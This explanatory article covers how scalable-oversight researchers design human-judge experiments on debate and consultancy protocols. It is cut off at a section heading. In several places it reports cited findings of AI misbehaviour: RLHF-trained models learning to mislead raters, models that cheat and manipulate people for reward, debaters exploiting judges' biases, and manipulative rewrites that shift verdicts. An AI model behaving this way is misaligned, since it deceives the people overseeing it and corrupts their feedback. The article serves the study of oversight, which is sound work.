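# Human-subjects experimental skills in scalable oversight research

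## What human-judge experiments in scalable oversight are and which skills they need

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people to correctly supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. Some researchers call it amplified oversight, the name used in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). A human-judge experiment tests such a method on people. Typically, participants answer difficult questions after hearing from experts who know more than they do and may be arguing for something false. The researchers know the correct answers and measure how often participants reach them. The experts can be people or language models, but either way the work is closer to experimental psychology than to machine learning, the field in which most AI safety researchers trained.

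### Why human approval can mislead a training process

Much of the behaviour of large language models comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare candidate answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects training only through people's choices. That may be good enough if the raters can check the answers. If they cannot, a wrong but convincing answer gets the same reward as a right one, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

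In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, then compared their verdicts with known answers. RLHF made the models better at convincing people without making them better at the tasks, though the researchers had not intended this. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on programming problems.

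Those models have long been superseded, but the worry remains. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the introduction to a 2026 lecture series by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, describes current training as producing models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. The consequence for training, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), is that "human approval does not indicate correctness" on tasks that are hard to supervise.

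### The main protocols, in one invented case

A protocol is the fixed set of rules for how experts, assistants and judges interact before a judge gives the final answer. The judge can be a person or a model. Suppose a tenant's boiler has failed and the judge must decide who pays for the repair under a forty-page lease. Two experts have the lease and an engineer's report, but the judge has neither. Researchers call this gap an information asymmetry, and they often create one by withholding a document from the judge.

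In a debate, the two experts argue for opposing answers. One says the landlord must pay and quotes a clause that requires the landlord to keep the heating in repair. The other quotes a later clause that makes tenants liable for damage they cause, and adds that the engineer found a blocked vent. The first expert replies by quoting the engineer, who dated the blockage to a year before the tenancy began. The judge correctly decides that the landlord must pay.

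Consultancy removes one of the experts. The remaining expert, the consultant, argues for the answer the researchers assigned, and the judge may ask questions. If the assigned answer is that the tenant pays, nobody present has a reason to bring up the date of the blockage. The researchers assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right in half the cases. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to argue for.

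Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use it as a stand-in for RLHF, where a person also hears from only one system. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

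In sandwiching, a different design, a person with no legal training would try to answer the lease question with a language model's help, and a housing lawyer would supply the correct answer for marking. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participant's and the lawyer's.

### Irving and Askell's argument

The case for testing these protocols on people goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written at OpenAI. When debate is used as a training method, the debaters learn only to win, and the judge alone decides who wins. The hope is that honesty is the best winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie more easily than a liar can defend it. But the liar can still win if the judge doesn't notice that the lie has been exposed, or doesn't care. So whether debate rewards honesty depends on how well people judge.

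A good judge can follow an argument that they could not have constructed. The lease judge would not have found the date of the blockage, but can see why it matters once someone quotes it. A judge who is sure that tenants always break things dismisses the date. The winning strategy with this judge is to appeal to that prejudice, and a debater trained on such verdicts will learn to do so. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. They conjecture that debate helps judges whose ability is above some threshold and magnifies the errors of judges below it.

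A threshold might arise because training can amplify a small difference between judges. Suppose a judge sides with the honest one of two well-practised debaters in a fraction q of debates. Training that rewards only victory pushes debaters towards honesty if q is 0.55 and towards deception if q is 0.45, so a difference of ten percentage points between judges determines whether the resulting system is honest. Real training would be messier, and Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". They note that the intermediate region could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

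Recent experiments give some support to both parts of this account but do not locate a threshold. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with consultancy it changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is real, but guessing would score 50%, and many of the debate judges had started with a false belief.

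In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues rewrote one side of debates about detective stories in a manipulative style, for instance by adding jargon or padding. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. They used only rewrites that had swayed at least one language model in a screening test, so the figure probably overstates the effect of average manipulative writing. However, a trained debater would also be selecting for manipulation that works. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used models as judges, describes judge hacking (winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors) as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

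Results from Carro and colleagues count against replacing human judges with models throughout. Debate raised the accuracy of one model judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the effect of debate differs between model judges, experiments with them are weak evidence of whether debate helps people.

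Irving and Askell also held that a background in machine learning is not enough preparation for running such experiments. In one of their own trials, two debaters argued a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater had no way of knowing what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. Letting the judge ask questions fixed the problem in the next trial. An experimental psychologist would have expected this kind of problem and checked early on how the judge understood the question. The misunderstanding made debate look worse than it was, but Irving and Askell worry more about experiments that make an ineffective method look effective.

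### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Irving and Askell mostly speak of a judge's ability as if it were one quantity. Seven years later Irving and four co-authors broke it into parts. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, which appeared through the AI Security Institute, argue that alignment is largely a human problem because human judgements enter at every stage of training, and that these judgements have had strikingly little study. They name five bottlenecks, which the lease case can illustrate:

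- Judgement is biased and sensitive to context. The judge may favour the expert who spoke first, or the one who sounded more like a lawyer.
- Values are plural and contested. Two raters can agree on every fact about the lease and still differ over whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one.
- Attention and throughput are limited. At fifteen minutes a debate, a judge finishes about thirty in a working day, and the last few get less care than the first.
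- Counterfactual reasoning is limited. In a consultancy the judge has to imagine the rebuttal that nobody made.
- Verification stops where expertise stops. A judge who knows no housing law cannot tell whether the quoted clause is even enforceable.

Most debate experiments are designed to study the last item on this list, but they also encounter the first. They rarely involve contested values, because they need questions with known answers to count successes. The list also makes a single threshold for when debate helps less plausible. A judge might be good enough at spotting weak arguments but still be too tired, or know too little about the subject, for debate to help.

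### How a study on people differs from a benchmark

To measure how well a model judges debates, a machine-learning researcher usually runs a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a script that counts the right answers. The model answers each question with no memory of the previous ones. If the instructions are confusing, the researcher rewrites them and runs the whole set again. Carro and colleagues tested both model and human judges for one paper, and collected more than 75,000 decisions from models but only 507 from people.

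Human judges remember what they have read, which affects how an experiment can compare conditions. When Liu and colleagues screened their debates with six language models, each model judged both the plain and the manipulated version with no memory of the other, so the two verdicts were directly comparable. A person who has read the plain version already knows the story, so the researchers used a between-subjects design, giving each participant one debate and comparing groups of different people. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions, which requires fewer people but lets one condition influence the next. Experimental design involves choosing between the two and accounting for what participants believed before they arrived. Carro and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate so that they could distinguish a judge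 whom the debate had corrected from one who knew the answer all along.

People also tire, skim and settle for the first answer that seems good enough. Psychologists call the last habit satisficing, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list it among the distortions in the human feedback used in training. A verdict from someone who never read the debate looks like any other in the data file. Measurement is the skill of making sure that a recorded answer reflects what the researcher thinks it reflects. Liu and colleagues made participants wait a minimum time before moving on from each speech and tested whether they had understood the story. They discarded 31 of 400 submissions because the participants had failed that test or had read faster than 400 words a minute.

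Some participants work out what the study is about and, often with the best intentions, supply the result the researchers seem to want. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics. Researchers again have to remove these through the study's design, often by changing the order of the questions. Liu and colleagues asked judges about manipulative style only after the verdict, because a judge who has just answered a question about jargon will start to look for it.

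Researchers need several skills to handle differences between people. Recruitment determines whose judgement the study measures. Both teams found participants through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid volunteers, and admitted only people with high approval ratings from earlier studies, so their results describe experienced and conscientious participants better than the public. When people label or score material that has no answer key, researchers also need to know the inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters give the same item the same score. If it is low, an average rating may hide the fact that raters interpreted the task differently.

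Researchers need statistics to separate a protocol's effect from chance differences in who took part. The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues found by pooling all 369 participants has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for the four individual manipulative styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none reached significance, because only a fraction of the participants had seen each style. The study had too little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, to show which styles work. Researchers who plan for this can recruit more people or test fewer hypotheses. Judgements can also depend on one another. Carro and colleagues had some participants deliberate in small groups and analysed those results by group, because people who have discussed a question do not provide independent evidence.

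Researchers need to understand research ethics because participants have rights and can be harmed. Carro and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from every participant. Liu and colleagues left out stories about serious crimes to spare people discomfort, and paid participants $4.50 for an expected fifteen minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Debate and consultancy experiments raise an additional problem because they deliberately show people persuasive arguments for claims the researchers know are false, and some participants will leave believing those claims.

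## Deciding which roles people must play

A team has to decide who will be the debaters, the consultant and the judge before it can choose its questions or recruit anyone. Each can be a person or a language model, and the choice largely determines the study's cost and what its result means. If models argue and people judge, the study measures how well people evaluate AI arguments. If models do both, readers have to assume that people would respond the same way.

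### Debaters and consultants

When Irving and Askell proposed these experiments in 2019, people had to play the debaters because language models could not argue well enough. That was still partly true four years later. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues found debate effective with skilled human debaters but ineffective with GPT-4 as the debater.

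A year later the models had become good enough, at least for questions about short stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The model wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and the researchers used a second prompt to pick the most persuasive one. Judges did far better with these debates than without them.

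By 2026 the best models could match or beat championship debaters in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Each held text conversations with members of the public and tried to raise their agreement with a policy the debater had chosen. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points when they returned.

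These conversations had no opponent and no correct answer, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. The AI systems' lead also depended on length and speed. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Debate experiments usually cap the length of speeches (Khan and colleagues set the limit at 150 words), so a tie is the fairer expectation there. Still, few research teams could hire anyone better than a championship debater, and those in the Hackenburg study cost £30 an hour before bonuses.

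Model debaters also give researchers more control. Two copies of one model are equally skilled, so neither answer wins because a better debater defended it. Khan and colleagues also varied skill deliberately by building twenty debaters of different strengths. With a model as judge, they found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This comparison would be very hard to run with human debaters.

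Models are less reliable in the dishonest role. Developers train commercial models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. This happened less when the story made the wrong answer fairly plausible. A debater who gives up easily makes debate look better than it would be against a determined liar. Human debaters who are paid to win are a useful check on this, unless the researchers can get a model without the honesty training. Carro and colleagues worried that two truthful models would end up saying the same thing in different words, so they required each debater to follow one consistent line of reasoning.

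AISI suggests using people where models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol. It proposes human trials of prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. Theorists designed it to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too well hidden for an opponent to find. AISI's 2025 agenda describes the protocol as empirically untested. Models have improved a lot since then, so a team should check whether a current model can follow the rules before training people to do so.

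People are less suitable than models as debaters when the debate includes cross-examination. Early human trials at OpenAI showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Cross-examination, the proposed remedy, lets a debater question an earlier snapshot of the opponent, from before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient. Researchers can restore a saved state of a model, but AISI points out that they cannot fully do this with a person.

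### The case for model judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, which took more than a thousand hours of paid time. Their final test alone, with 47 questions per judge, ran for four weeks. Kenton and colleagues used models in place of human judges to cut costs and iterate faster. They made about five million model calls across nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images. This let them vary the number of rounds, the order of the answers and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn, and they found that few of these variations made much difference. With people, each variation would have needed its own experiment.

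Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less clear. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma7B. When everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 did better with debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma7B did worse, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which also played the debaters. So whether debate appeared to help depended on which model stood in for the person, and we cannot tell from the experiment which model a person most resembles.

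Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy. The judges were about as likely to be convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. The judges caught wrong choices much more often when a second debater argued back. This is a useful warning about training on the verdicts of weak judges, and the study found it without human participants. But Kenton and colleagues list the absence of people as a limitation, and say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments. They also suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates.

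### People and models judging the same debates

Khan and colleagues used both kinds of judge, which makes their study a good test of the stand-in. These are their main results.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised judge accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people and models. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and 6 for models. Debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 with model judges. A team that had used only models would have picked the better protocol but overestimated its advantage by about a factor of two. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, so an unselected group might have produced a different lead.

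The study also separated questioning from judging. In one version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person read the transcript and decided. In debate, people were just as accurate when they only read the transcript as when they questioned the debaters. If this holds for other tasks, researchers can generate transcripts in advance and need people only for the verdicts. It may not hold when judges misunderstand the question, as the lay judge did in Irving and Askell's trial.

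In an October 2026 NeurIPS paper, Carro and colleagues reported that people and models diverged on whether debate helps at all. They divided 507 people among five conditions. One group had a consultancy. Two groups read a debate, after which one group answered the question debated and the other a related question. The last two groups discussed the debate before deciding, one with other people and the other with two language models. In each condition, about half the participants began with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one, so debate could mislead about as many people as it could correct. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden document, so its advantage over the judges came from what it already knew and how well it could argue.

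The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes only from the second of these groups, which had about a fifth of the participants. Among people who answered a related question, accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the uncertainty is large enough that it might not.

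Among the model judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly when the researchers did not alter the models' beliefs. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not change significantly, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. They started between 85% and 93%, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little, whereas the people who read the same debates started below chance. In Khan and colleagues' study, the story was hidden from the models, so they could not have known the answers, which may be why debate helped them.

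Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like their human participants by telling the models what to believe. When told to hold the false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 13.1% of cases before the debate and 8.1% after it. Among people, by contrast, debate corrected far more beliefs than it overturned. The prompt told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues accept that the model may have been following conflicting instructions rather than revising a belief.

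An earlier study got better results from a similar technique. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o personas copied from their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates about COVID-19 claims, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. These debaters knew the judge's persona and could tailor their arguments to it, which they could not do for people. When the debaters did not know the persona, the judges with personas were right 77.3% of the time. Rahman and colleagues conclude that such judges could be useful for supervising advanced models.

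### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse stand-in

That conclusion may be right if the aim is to get correct verdicts. If the aim is to predict what people will decide, a different result from the same study matters more. Rahman and colleagues gave the models the claims that people had judged and counted how often the verdicts matched. With debate, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. The personas had made it more accurate without making it more like the participants. (In consultancy they did help, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.)

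Even 66.1% agreement is less than it sounds. Two judges who are right 70% and 77% of the time will agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right. If the reported accuracies also apply to the sessions in the agreement analysis, GPT-4o with a persona made only about three in ten of the mistakes that people made, compared with nearly half without a persona. This rough calculation suggests that the personas made GPT-4o a better judge but worse at reproducing human mistakes, though it would help to know how often two people agree on the same claims.

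The errors matter because a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose the debater in the lease case relies on a clause that no court would enforce. A model judge that has read a lot of housing law would ignore the clause and decide correctly, but most people would be misled. An experiment with the model judge would show high accuracy without revealing that training against human judges would reward this trick.

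Models also make mistakes that people do not. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges were overconfident in debates where people were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, with more than 98% confidence both times. A team could spend weeks adjusting a protocol to prevent this without helping human judges. Other weaknesses may be shared, but researchers can't tell which without testing people as well. Model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations containing more factual claims persuaded people more, with inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones.

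*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of model judges on a related task, rating the quality of debate speeches. It measured how well human raters agreed with each other, then replaced one person at a time with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining people as well as another person did, and some, such as Qwen-72B, agreed better. But the strongest models tended to give lower scores than people did. This might be acceptable in a study that only needs to know which of two speeches is better, but a study that counts speeches above a fixed score would get too low a total. It is also easier for a model to imitate how people rate a speech than how they are misled by one.

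### A rule for choosing

The judge should be whoever the conclusion is about. A study needs human judges if it measures whether people reach the truth, how sure they are, which manipulations fool them, or how much better one protocol works for them than another. If a developer intends to use a model as the judge in training, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that model should also be the judge in the study, and humans would be a poor substitute. Debaters and consultants can be models unless current models cannot follow the protocol or the study needs a more determined liar than a commercial model will be.

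Models are well suited to pilot studies that look for faults in the set-up, such as questions that can be answered without the debate, a dishonest debater that keeps conceding, or verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. Models can also help to shorten a protocol. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used only models to study debates about code and logic puzzles, in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. A team planning a human study of similar tasks could start from the shorter version and halve each participant's reading.

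The same study shows the limits of a pilot with models. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony rather than check it. Researchers can measure a critic's ability without recruiting anyone to judge a debate, but they need human judges to learn whether people check an objection or simply accept it. Liu and colleagues sensibly used models to find manipulative rewrites that might work, then tested them on people.

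A team whose pilot on models fails has good reason to repair the set-up, but it shouldn't abandon the protocol on that evidence alone. If Carro and colleagues had tried their debates only on Claude Sonnet 4, they would have seen accuracy fall and might never have shown the debates to people. Before a team relies on a model judge for its main results, it should have both people and the model evaluate the same transcripts, at least a hundred of them, and compare which ones each gets wrong. At the error rate in Rahman and colleagues' study, people would misjudge about thirty in a hundred, and the team could check whether the model makes the same mistakes.

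## Designing the task and the comparison

Once a team has settled the roles, it needs questions for the judges to answer and a baseline to compare the protocol with. Mistakes in either are hard to fix afterwards. Debate will look unnecessary if judges can guess the answers, and almost any protocol will look good if the baseline is too weak.

### What makes a usable question

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for a debate task, of which the last two are optional.

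| Criterion | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The researchers know the true answer | Nobody can tell whether the judge was right |
| The false answer is plausible | The honest debater wins however poor the judge is |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Asking the judge directly would do as well |
| A complete argument is too long for the debate | One debater can prove the answer, and the opponent's replies don't matter |
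| The judge can check some facts | It is one debater's word against the other's |
| Lying produces no "tells" | Judges catch a hesitant human liar, which wouldn't help them against an AI |
| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | The study is too small to show anything |
| The task engages known biases | The results may not hold for prejudiced judges |
| The task is realistic | The results may not carry over to science or ethics |

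The first two criteria conflict, because a question must be easy enough that experts agree on the answer and hard enough that a layperson could believe the wrong one. "Who is the landlord?" fails as a question about the lease because anyone can answer it, and "Is the rent fair?" fails because it has no agreed answer. The other criteria conflict with the need for many questions, because each one rules some out. Realism restricts the choice most, since artificial tasks easily meet most of the other criteria.

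Irving and Askell built one such artificial task. Two debaters, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog. One tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles to show the judge where an ear or a wall supposedly is, and at the end each reveals a single pixel, the only part of the debate that can't be a lie. The honest debater tries to narrow the disagreement until one pixel settles it, and usually won in informal play. But a judge can undermine the experiment by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name details of the picture. The honest debater just describes it, while the liar has to invent a consistent scene quickly. A language model wouldn't have that difficulty, so an honest win obtained this way isn't evidence about AI.

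Debates between experts in law, physics or even football are more realistic. Researchers can treat whatever the experts agree on as the correct answer, which is only approximately true but good enough for an experiment. However, experts are costly, and many have only practised telling the truth. If those assigned to lie do it badly, debate will seem to favour honesty more than it does.

In *Writeup*, their account of human debates at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues add that debaters must understand why the answer is right. Videos clearly showed the answer to one question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, but no debater could find a convincing explanation for it. Other questions seemed fine until someone wrote the dishonest argument and found it quite reasonable, because the question was underspecified. A team can avoid this by writing the best case for the false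 answer before accepting a question.

### A worked example: debates about unread stories

Later debate experiments adopted the consultancy comparison from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The study is a good model because nearly every rule guards against a specific problem. The debaters and judges were people, though the team later added GPT-4 as a debater. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions, and concerned science-fiction stories about 27,700 characters long, which only the debaters could read.

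The collection helps researchers find questions that have known answers but also plausible wrong ones, because two sets of readers tested each question, one with 45 seconds to look at the story and one with unlimited time. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most of the first set got wrong and all of the second set got right. They also required that the answer depend on more than a sentence or two of the story, so that a debater could rarely settle the question with one quotation. Each debate offered two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers with unlimited time had most often picked as the best distractor. With two answers, one debater always defends the correct one, and a judge who guesses scores 50% on average.

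Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge gives judges little help. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This even starting point makes the results easy to interpret, but it also means the study did not test judges who start with a strong false belief, as many of Carro and colleagues' participants did.

Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word, which gave the judge facts that neither debater could fake. The limit on quotations stopped debaters from simply showing the judge the story. Judges also lost a little of their score for each extra round, which discouraged them from prolonging the debate until they had read most of the story. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

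The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. If one had gone first, that debater could have framed the question for both. Writing simultaneously also forced the liar to commit to a version of events before knowing what the honest debater would say. After that, they took turns, which made the argument easier to follow. The judge saw neither speech in a round until both debaters had finished, because liars often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away. Participants learned each other's identities only after they had filled in a feedback form.

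The judge could comment or ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. Debaters therefore never knew which speech would be their last, and their opponent might still rebut any false claim. In earlier experiments that also used QuALITY, Alicia Parrish and colleagues allowed only one or two turns and found that debate did not help. Their judges also had 90 seconds to skim the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that both differences mattered, because having so few turns gave debaters less reason to be careful and skimming the story gave judges less reason to listen to them.

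Finally, nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because the quotations in one debate would have given the judge knowledge of the story to use in the next.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, a difference that narrowly reached statistical significance. The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some official answers were arguable or wrong. Debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies.

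With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, and the researchers detected no difference. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the two conditions had only 163 sessions in total. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about ±12 points, so debate's true advantage could still have been close to the one found with human debaters. GPT-4 was also less convincing than humans when it argued for the wrong answer. Human consultants who did so deceived the judge 40% of the time, but with GPT-4 judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct answer. If a dishonest consultant is that unconvincing, there is little deception for debate to prevent, which could explain why debate showed no advantage. Khan and colleagues' results with more persuasive models a year later fit this explanation.

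### What to compare the protocol with

An accuracy of 84% means little until we know what the judges would have managed some other way. Researchers mainly use four comparisons.

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What a better result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the possible answers | The protocol gives the judge something useful |
| Consultancy | One expert, assigned the wrong answer half the time | An opponent protects the judge from an expert who often deceives |
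| Open consultancy | One expert, who chooses which answer to defend | The protocol improves on asking a model and hearing its reasons |
| Arguments for both answers | A case for each answer, with no rebuttals | Rebuttal adds something to hearing both sides |

When judges can't read the source, comparing a protocol against unaided judging is almost useless. A judge who knows nothing about the story will be right about half the time, and any protocol that provides a few quotations should do better. The comparison is more informative when judges know something about the subject, because a protocol might then make them less accurate. In their work on training, Elasky and colleagues also compare debate against a baseline in which the judge sees the stronger model's answer but no arguments.

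Consultancy is a fairer comparison if the judge receives the same amount of material as in debate. Michael and colleagues gave the single consultant 1,500 characters per turn, with up to 500 characters of quotation, which was twice the space of a debater. Otherwise debate might have done better merely because its judges had more to read.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to using consultancy as a baseline. They say that when debate beats consultancy, this shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is worth establishing once, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two protocols that both beat consultancy.

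They propose to measure how much an expert gains by telling the truth. Let p(T) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an expert has argued for it, and let p(F) be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an expert has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log p(T) − log p(F).

If the judge gives an honest expert's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest expert's answer 0.6, the agent score difference, measured in log probability, is about 0.29, so the honest expert gets the higher reward. The argument for this measure is that training responds to rewards. A judge that always believes the model would be very accurate on the paper's grade-school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time. But the model would have received the same reward for lying, so the agent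 score difference would be zero.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 of these problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a second version of the score that can't become infinite and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, a judge working alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Questioning a consultant was much worse here than having no help. A study that compared debate only with consultancy would have found an enormous advantage for debate, even though debate was only slightly better than a judge working alone. The experiment was small and used only an AI judge, so consultancy may be less harmful to human judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, it clearly beat guessing.

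The objection to consultancy is stronger than the objection to measuring accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' formula for their second version simplifies to 2 × (p(T) − p(F)). When researchers assign the wrong answer exactly half the time, the judge's average probability for the truth is ½ + ½ × (p(T) − p(F)), so the two measures always rank protocols in the same order. By this conversion, the judge gave the truth an average probability of about 0.85 in debate, 0.81 alone and 0.58 in consultancy. The measures can rank protocols differently when the expert chooses which answer to defend, as in the example of the credulous judge above, or when researchers use the logarithmic version.

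Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who is deliberately deceptive half the time. They accept that a real model may be right more often. Their reasoning justifies using consultancy to test whether an opponent protects people from a lying expert, but it doesn't help a team that wants to know whether debate is better than another serious protocol, or than an assistant that is usually right.

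Researchers need open consultancy to study an assistant that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that trusting the expert doesn't help in ordinary consultancy, whereas trusting a good model usually leads to the right answer. But a person who trusts the model may also accept its errors. The researchers told participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and used questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the 192 participants read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not improve their accuracy overall.

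Any such study should compare its judges with someone who accepts every answer, since that person would have scored 75% here. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 sandwiching experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This would make sense if people did best by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error.

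Open consultancy has two drawbacks. With a model that is right 75% of the time, only a quarter of the sessions contain an error to catch, compared with half in ordinary consultancy, so a study needs twice as many sessions to observe the same number of errors. Its results also depend on how honest current models are. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term, meant a consultant trained to convince the evaluator, and such a consultant would be harder to beat. Kenton and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues omitted that training, and even their weaker version was hard to beat reliably.

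The most direct way to test whether debating matters is to compare a full debate with a condition in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but no replies. If the judge in the lease case reads one statement for the landlord and one for the tenant, any further gain from a full debate must come from the replies. Recchia and colleagues note that Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found a version of this condition, called double consultancy, to be the strongest of the comparisons they tried. A team that claims debate works because opponents expose each other's lies should include this comparison, and can keep ordinary consultancy to show what happens without an opponent.

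### Assigning judges and questions to conditions

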